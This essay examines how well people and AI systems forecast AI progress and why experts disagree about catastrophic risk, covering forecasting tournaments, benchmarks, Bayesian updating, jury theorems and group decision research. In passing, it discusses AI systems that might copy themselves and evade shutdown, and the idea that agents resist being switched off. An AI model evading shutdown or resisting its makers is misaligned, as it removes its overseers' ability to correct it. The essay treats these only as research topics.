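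The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panel members twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is "technology of the century". The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more.

### What one early proof shows

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. In an earlier round, the same panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. This summer, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one this year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Forecasts on the website Metaculus put the Riemann proof in the 2040s in July, and still put it in 2035 a week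 before it came.

thezvi thinks it is slightly unfair to treat those dates as current, because many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date. Their real view was probably somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. Someone also asked Claude for the chance of a proof within about 40 days. Claude said 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its biggest mistake was to ignore what the question itself suggested, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist.

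A forecast of 5% can still be reasonable after the event has happened, because one in twenty such events should happen. But the proof is a reason to trust some forecasters more than others. Someone who had said 50% gave the outcome ten times the probability of someone who had said 5%, so by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of the first person's view should rise tenfold. An onlooker who had thought the 5% view 20 times as likely to be right should now think it only twice as likely.

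People can also overreact. Within about a week, real-money prediction markets went from a 5% chance to more than a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, before 2028. thezvi thinks 5% was too low but the jump was too large. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, which would be right only if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this November was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is settled before 2028 as in one where it isn't.

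A lucky guess shows even less, because anyone who makes enough colourful predictions will sometimes get one right. In July one person posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis falls on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community vouched for the proof. In the same story, Gödel's incompleteness theorem falls the following February.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and so have AI forecasters. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to dismiss than a single error. If the results of the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' predictions and 1 in 500 based on the domain experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1.

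But the four results were not independent, because the same advances in AI contributed to all of them. In the extreme case, where olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, which the superforecasters put at 1 in 43 and the experts at 1 in 12. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true figure is unknown, but it must lie between this and the figure for independent results.

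Forecasting researchers disagree about why forecasters did poorly on AI from 2022 to 2026. Some see one large set of correlated errors, of the kind that even good forecasters make occasionally, and expect their results on AI to return to normal. Others think the usual method of good forecasters, which is to start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, fails for AI. In most fields this method beats reasoning from a big theory, but the theory that more computing power and data reliably produce better models has so far done better for AI. The record is still too short to choose between these explanations.

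### Do AI systems now forecast better than people?

AI systems have become good forecasters themselves. They search the news, work out how often similar things have happened and combine several models' estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes buying a forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

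The Forecasting Research Institute compares human and AI forecasts on a test called ForecastBench. Half of the questions are about regularly updated data, such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, where a lower score is better.

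In February 2026 the expert panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters on this test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033. Many who gave early dates said the achievement wouldn't mean much, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the startup Cassi had overtaken them on the market questions, but its lead was too small to rule out luck.

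Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their results with the superforecasters'. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn.

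The company's other objection is that the forecasters can see the market price when they answer a market question. One AI model's forecasts had a nearly perfect correlation (0.994) with those prices, so it may have copied them. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) tested how much each entry improved on the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price shown to the forecasters, and none clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 on its 100-point scale without the price, about what they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but repeating it would have scored 70.9.

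In that analysis, the Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market price, and both had seen it. The market half of the test therefore mostly shows that neither people nor machines add much information to the market price.

Metaculus offers a fairer comparison because people and bots answer the same questions over the same few days. Between January and April 2026, ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, competed with the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' answers so that the bots could not copy them. It scores each question as 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and *p* is the probability that the Pros gave. Metaculus reports an average score of −1.25, so the bots typically gave the true outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did. That difference could easily be due to chance. In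 the second quarter of 2025, the score was −20, or about 18% less.

Nine of the ten Pros, forecasting as individuals, still beat every bot. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that Metaculus Pros differ from its superforecasters, who rely on teamwork.

Forecasting bots kept improving. In February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. In July its forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Metaculus Cup, an open competition for people and machines. On 5 September a bot won, and other bots came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Hindustan Times points out that a four-month competition cannot test forecasts several years ahead.

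Some forecasters have changed their minds. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who wrote last year that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters now thinks it is close to doing so. The writer works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and so has a stake in the answer, but has also watched its bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and follow Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

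Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against fears of imminent superintelligence, predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think that much of the future is random and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. So far AI and human forecasters are tied, which could mean that both have reached that limit or that AI is still improving and will pull ahead. Another year or two of results should show which is true.

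These tests leave out the questions that matter most for managing the danger, so even a clear win for AI would not show that it can answer them. Those questions are usually conditional, such as how much a pause in training would reduce the chance of an accident. About a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers told Astral Codex Ten that the systems are probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a better test.

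AI systems also seem to share people's blind spot about AI. Researchers at the institute said that telling a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix this, because the system just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow. When two AI forecasters put the chance of a verified treaty between the US and China to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%, Astral Codex Ten concluded that such questions were probably too hard for them. It admitted that this looked bad, because it had just complained that other people would refuse to trust AI forecasts.

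### Near, measured and on trend

Forecasters do well when a question is about the next year or so, has an agreed measure, and follows a steady trend. The AI tests in the 2025 survey nearly met all three conditions. Forecasts of revenue had an agreed measure and covered only a year, but revenue growth suddenly sped up. METR's time horizon had a steady trend until the measure began to fail. A mathematical proof has no trend to follow, since a problem is either solved or unsolved.

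Expertise doesn't remove these limits. Domain experts gave large changes more weight than superforecasters did, which helped them on AI but misled them on hydrogen and carbon capture. Extending a trend is often the better way to forecast the next few months, but the forecaster has to notice when the trend breaks. Knowledge of the subject ought to help with that, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

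An AI catastrophe meets none of the three conditions, because it may be years away, has no agreed measure and has no earlier cases from which to draw a trend. The tournament participants with the best scores on short-range forecasts held much the same range of views on long-term risk as those with the worst.

The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the domain experts at 9%.

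## Why do experts disagree so widely about the danger, and whom should an outsider believe?

Forecasts for the end of the century differ far more than forecasts of next year's test scores. The term p(doom) often refers to a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

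### How far apart they are

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better guide to the gap than two outspoken individuals, because everyone in it answered the same questions. It defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of each by 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI alone from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

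| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. They had four months to persuade each other, and the organisers paid for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

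In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of the same size by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put it at 2% if progress until 2030 is slow and AI is a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. The tournament's AI experts had said 12% four years earlier, when the systems were much weaker. Rapid progress since then has not obviously raised experts' estimates, although the panel is a different set of people.

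The two groups agree much more about smaller disasters. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

### Eight weeks of arguing

In April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about the danger. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%. The useful finding is that the gap between the groups closed very little. Its size doesn't measure disagreement among experts in general, because the organisers chose people for their opposing views.

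The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population under a million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists who believed it. Everyone debated on a forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

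By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Some of this change had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

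The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on the best ones. For each question, people estimated how likely the event was and how they would answer the main question if it happened. The table shows the median answers for five of these events. Without any such news, the median estimate on the main question was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants.

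| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: estimate if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
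| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The evaluators' finding narrowed the gap more than any of the others, but not by much. The typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, are 22.7 points apart: Blake, a sceptic, is at 0.2% and Yael, a concerned participant, is at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19. Blake and Yael's combined estimate of the chance of such a finding is 22%, so on average they should expect the gap to shrink by only about one point, or 5%, mostly because Yael would worry less if evaluators found nothing alarming.

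Experts disagree so widely partly because sceptics who expected to be convinced later would already have raised their estimates. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

For each side, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted the superforecasters, and the concerned trusted five safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their own views at all if the researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation for this pattern is that people expect those they trust to change their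 minds only for a good reason, though both sides may simply have been deferring to friends.

The sceptics thought AI had a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned thought it had a 10% chance. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 surprised nearly everyone, but neither side had expected such a result to do much to settle their dispute.

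Scholars with opposing views often fail to converge when they work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

### Do the sceptics know less?

Experts may disagree partly because some have never encountered the main arguments. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning about several ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the tendency for agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A machine built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both fail if unplugged. Without this idea, it is hard to see why anyone expects an AI with harmless goals to resist its makers.

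About 63% of the respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

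The data only weakly support this explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And many respondents accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

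Giving people the arguments has not changed their views much either. Field had respondents read a short passage, sometimes by a leading researcher who fears AI, and their opinions barely changed. The sceptics in the 2023 project read far more and held the same views at the end. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew less than other respondents about the harder parts of machine learning.

### Different starting points

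The sceptics in the 2023 project tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to disappear within a few decades. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on new continents. People usually take a starting probability from past cases, but they first have to decide which cases AI resembles. No new technology has ever ended humanity, but extinctions are common when species of very unequal intelligence meet.

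Such a difference can survive shared evidence. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both see a finding that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, both multiply their odds by ten, which moves the first to about 1% and the second to 71%. They are now 70 points apart, even though they reasoned in the same way. To reach 20%, the first person would need evidence 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The median sceptic treated the evaluators' finding in the table as roughly ten-to-one evidence, so this would take two or three independent findings of that strength.

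The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. That assumption was plainly false in the 2023 project.

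Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants in the tournament disagreed because they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. They may have honestly expected ordinary progress for some years and disaster later. But they also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is easier to explain if they had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

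Each side also thinks the other's story needs too many things to happen. Sceptics said that extinction requires a long chain of events, all within a few decades, while concerned participants said that survival does. If extinction needs five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is about 3%. If survival needs five independent things to go right at the same odds, the chance of extinction is about 97%. Careful multiplication can therefore give either answer, depending on which outcome a person treats as the default.

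Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued about this online. One suggested that the concerned side needs longer arguments only because it is predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length, and that failing to persuade proven forecasters is a bad sign. That reply has some merit, but someone who reasons only from precedent will always consider an unprecedented event improbable.

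### Definitions and wording

Much of the dispute in the 2023 project was about dates. Both sides thought AI would probably be better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (sceptics put the probability at 90%, the concerned group at 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would be slow to master physical work, or that people would build powerful systems and decide not to use them widely.

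Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The two groups gave similar estimates, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. For the same outcomes before 2100, the estimates were 7.6% and 35%, so the choice of deadline explains much of the gap but not all of it.

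Small changes in wording can matter even more. The institute once asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed, since experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect was so large that even a small fraction of it would change their answers noticeably. Wording can explain why two groups who answered the same question in the same format disagreed only if one group is more easily swayed.

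The 2026 panel's figures are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so anyone who wants a single estimate must know how likely each scenario is. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone almost certain that 30% would choose a scenario and someone who thought that result barely more likely than not would both answer 30%, so the answers don't show how likely the scenario is. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its description of the result.

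The correction changes the overall chance of catastrophe. That chance would be about 3.8% if rapid progress really had a 23% chance and slow progress the remaining 77%. It would be 6.8% if rapid progress had a 60% chance. These figures ignore the panel's middle scenario and are only rough, because medians don't combine exactly.

Critics also complained that even the slowest scenario assumed too much progress, so people who expected less had nothing to choose. One of the survey's designers replied that the panel only had to pick the best match. The slow scenario now looks too slow in at least one respect, because it had AI systems rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems, which is no longer true in mathematics.

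### Who answers

A survey includes only people who agree to take part. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Both facts suggest that the experts were unusually open to the idea of a catastrophe.

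The tournament's experts may not have been the right ones either. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

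About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and 43% of the respondents agreed that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. If none of the people who didn't reply hold that view, the figure for everyone Field contacted is about 4%, and if all of them do, it is about 94%. The true figure is surely somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the survey. Self-selection probably explains some of the difference between group averages, but it doesn't explain why a person keeps the same view after hearing the other side for 80 hours.

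### Why a good record doesn't settle it

When forecasters disagree, the usual advice is to trust those who have been right more often, just as it makes sense to take an umbrella if the weather service with the better record predicts rain. This works only if the better forecasters mostly agree with each other.

In the tournament, how accurately people forecast was almost unrelated to how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the questions with known outcomes and compared their views on risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The test was not very powerful, because only 38 questions had outcomes and the most and least accurate groups it compared differed by just 0.18 standard deviations. A stronger test will have to wait for the questions that resolve in 2030.

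An outsider might judge the two groups only on the AI questions, where the domain experts did better than the superforecasters. That is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill people, because in 2023 both sides expected powerful AI and disagreed about what would follow. Not all good forecasters side with the superforecasters, either. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6% in summer 2022 and 15% a year later.

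As a substitute for a track record, the tournament's organisers scored people on how well they predicted each other's answers. The best predictors gave lower estimates of every risk. The method has worked in earlier experiments, according to Astral Codex Ten, but a person may predict their colleagues' answers well and still be wrong about AI.

### Goldman's five tests

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at their arguments, how many other experts support them, their ratings from qualified assessors, their interests and biases, and their track records.

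Comparing arguments can still partly help an outsider. Someone who can't judge whether a superintelligence would develop dangerous goals can notice when one side relies on a claim that has since proved false. McCluskey met one person in the tournament who doubted AI because its grasp of cause and effect seemed a mystery, and many who thought recent progress was hype. The argument that progress was hype looks weaker now. But eight weeks of close examination in 2023 did not refute the better arguments on either side, and an outsider with less time is unlikely to do better.

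Counting how many experts agree works for modest claims. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents, including most of those outside safety research, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Counting fails for p(doom) because the result depends on whom one includes. Sceptics and people concerned about the danger would choose different authorities and mostly ignore the other side's.

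An outsider can use credentials to rule out people who know nothing about the subject, but not to choose among the rest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, shared the Turing Award and hold opposite views on the danger. A university can certify that someone understands machine learning, and a forecasting tournament can show that someone predicts elections well, but no institution certifies that a person can judge the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

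Interests and biases are the easiest to check, and both sides have them. People who work for AI companies may gain by playing down the danger, or by making their products sound powerful. One reader of the 2023 summary observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, a flattering thing to believe. Superforecasters have less at stake, though people who have done well by expecting little change may be slow to see an exception. Testimony against a person's own interest deserves extra weight. Christiano's warning about AI takeover counts for a little more because he sits on the board of the foundation linked to OpenAI.

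Track records are almost no help in deciding whom to believe. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for new forecasting tournaments, describes long-term debates as prone to stall because people lack reliable ways to weigh the competing claims. An outsider can, however, check whether people keep their word. The participants in 2023 wrote down what would change their minds, so by 2030 outsiders will be able to see who changed their mind when the evidence arrived and who made an excuse not to. People who keep their word are not necessarily right, but they deserve more trust than those who don't.

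An outsider can also rely on what both sides accept. Both expect very capable AI this century and see a substantial chance that it will eventually do severe harm. Many sceptics thought their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates in Lex Fridman's podcast, separates moral premises from factual ones. The sceptic who made the 1% comparison disagreed with the concerned participants about the facts but apparently not about what to do.

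Anyone who wants a single estimate still has to choose one. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought AI had a 33% chance of causing extinction before he read the tournament's results. The experts and superforecasters, who had good incentives, both gave much lower estimates. He felt he ought to defer to them but found some of the sceptics' arguments weak, so he settled on 20% to 25%, still several times either group's estimate.

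Trusting both sides equally doesn't produce one answer either, because the result depends on how one averages their estimates. The ordinary average of the final estimates in the 2023 project, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. Multiplying their odds and taking the square root gives 1.7%.

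## Does a group judge better than its best member?

An outsider who can't choose between experts could combine their judgments instead. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. This works because people's mistakes partly cancel out, so it doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes on yes-or-no questions. If each member of a group has the same chance of being right, above one half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

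If three people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
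|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A group can therefore be more reliable than its average member and still be worse than its best one. Suppose one of the three voters is right 80% of the time and the others 60%. The majority is right 74% of the time, so the group would do better to let the best member decide. It takes 17 people who are each right 60% of the time to match one who is right 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes how adding a weaker member to a committee lowers the average reliability but makes it easier for the others to outvote any one person's mistake.

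A group can let its best member decide only if it knows who that is. Members' competence is often unknown, which is one argument for a larger group. That argument is fairly strong for AI catastrophes, since nobody has a track record of predicting them.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as "Will AI kill more than a million people by 2030?" The answer to "Should companies pause training?" depends partly on values, and some voters may be thinking of their own country's interests while others are thinking of humanity's. A majority vote may still be a fair way to decide, but the theorem gives no reason to call the result correct unless the voters agree on what would make it correct.

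### Averaging numbers

Surveys about AI usually ask for a number, not a vote. An exact rule connects the error of an average with the errors of the guesses behind it:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the guesses

The spread is the average squared distance between each guess and the group's average. Suppose the truth is 40 and three people guess 10, 20 and 60. Their average is 30, which misses by 10, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. The guesses are 20, 10 and 30 away from the group's average, so the spread is (400 + 100 + 900)/3 = 466.7. Subtracting the spread from the average individual squared error gives the group's squared error, 566.7 − 466.7 = 100.

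This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of guesses. Because the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. In the example, the average is closer than any of the three guesses because two were too low and one was too high. If the third person had guessed 38, the average would have been about 23, much further off than that person's own guess.

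The rule also applies to the Brier score, which is a squared error. If one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens, they score 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41 on average. Their averaged forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Disagreement helps a group only when it comes from people who are reasonably accurate in different ways. In the first example, a fourth person who guessed 400 would increase the spread of the guesses, but would increase the average squared error even more, so the group's estimate would be worse.

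### Mistakes that people share

Suppose that each expert's error has a variance of σ², meaning that the squared error averages σ² over many questions on which experts are as likely to guess too high as too low. Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average of *n* experts is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Adding experts shrinks only the second part. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.505σ², about the same as the 0.5σ² for two experts with unrelated errors.

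| Correlation between errors | Independent experts that 100 are worth | The most that any number are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors of a hundred experts have a correlation of 0.5, one expert whose typical error is about 30% smaller than the others' is as accurate as the average of the hundred estimates.

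Experts who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes. They may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked under the same distractions. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't remove these shared causes of error.

Copying makes matters worse. In one classical model, each member copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time on their own, and the other 100 members each have a 50% chance of copying. When the leader is right, each of them is right 80% of the time, and the majority is almost certainly right. When the leader is wrong, each is right only 30% of the time, and the majority is almost certainly wrong. The group is therefore right about as often as its leader, 60% of the time, whereas 101 independent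 voters would be right 98% of the time. In a very large group with the same individual accuracy, the majority does no better than the leader whenever the chance of copying exceeds one in six.

Misleading evidence also limits how accurate a group can be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts". Suppose the members share evidence that is sound 80% of the time, and each member is right 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, one member is right 62% of the time, a majority vote of 11 members about 75%, and a majority vote of 101 about 80%. No larger group can do better than 80%.

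### How alike are AI experts?

Nobody can yet measure the correlation between experts' errors about AI catastrophes, because none of their long-range forecasts has an outcome, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. Machine-learning researchers have read many of the same papers. A few companies employ many of the people who know the newest models, and also produce much of the evidence about those models. Superforecasters and domain experts have also erred in the same direction on AI progress, with both groups underestimating all four AI results in the 2022 tournament.

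The wide range of p(doom) estimates shows, to some extent, that experts make different mistakes. But part of each expert's error is shared with the others. The shared part shifts every estimate in the same direction without changing the spread, so no survey can detect it until the outcome is known. Even if a hundred estimates fell close together, the experts could all have made the same mistake.

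The 22 participants in the 2023 debate seem to have contributed closer to two independent opinions than 22, because each side trusted its own authorities. Recruiting a hundred more people from either side would probably have added little.

### Pooling knowledge

Averaging people's estimates doesn't combine what they know. Suppose one engineer knows that a valve sticks in freezing weather, and another knows that tomorrow will be freezing. Each puts the chance of a leak tomorrow at 1%, so their average is also 1%, but anyone who knew both facts would shut down the plant. To put the two facts together, the engineers have to talk, and groups are bad at mentioning what only one member knows.

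In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every student read all the attributes, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

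In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided up the information. Each student read only two of A's good points but all four of its bad ones. In one version, each student also read all of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. Together, the four members of each group still had all the information, and they had been told that other members might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose A.

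Discussion didn't correct the students' preferences. In the version that favoured B, 61% of students preferred B before they talked and 75% afterwards, while support for A, the best candidate, fell from 25% to 20%. The seven groups that chose A each had, by chance, at least two members who already preferred A. Across the whole experiment, when three or four members began with the same favourite, the group chose that candidate 30 times out of 31. After the discussions, students in the divided groups remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points before talking.

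Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member can see from their own information which option is best. The students might have had different tastes or not cared who won, so Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, labelled every attribute as positive, neutral or negative and paid students more for choosing a better candidate. Groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. In a second experiment, with fewer facts to remember, groups uncovered 35% of the hidden profiles, when they should have uncovered a little over 75% by sharing everything they remembered.

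Lightle and colleagues traced most of the shortfall to a difference in which mistakes students could correct. When a student misremembered something all four had read, the others corrected it, but they couldn't correct a mistake about something only that student had read. Corrections therefore kept strengthening the shared information, which favoured the wrong candidate. When students could take their information sheets into the discussion, nearly all the groups chose correctly. That test had only 24 students, but it suggests that written records would help more than urging people to speak up.

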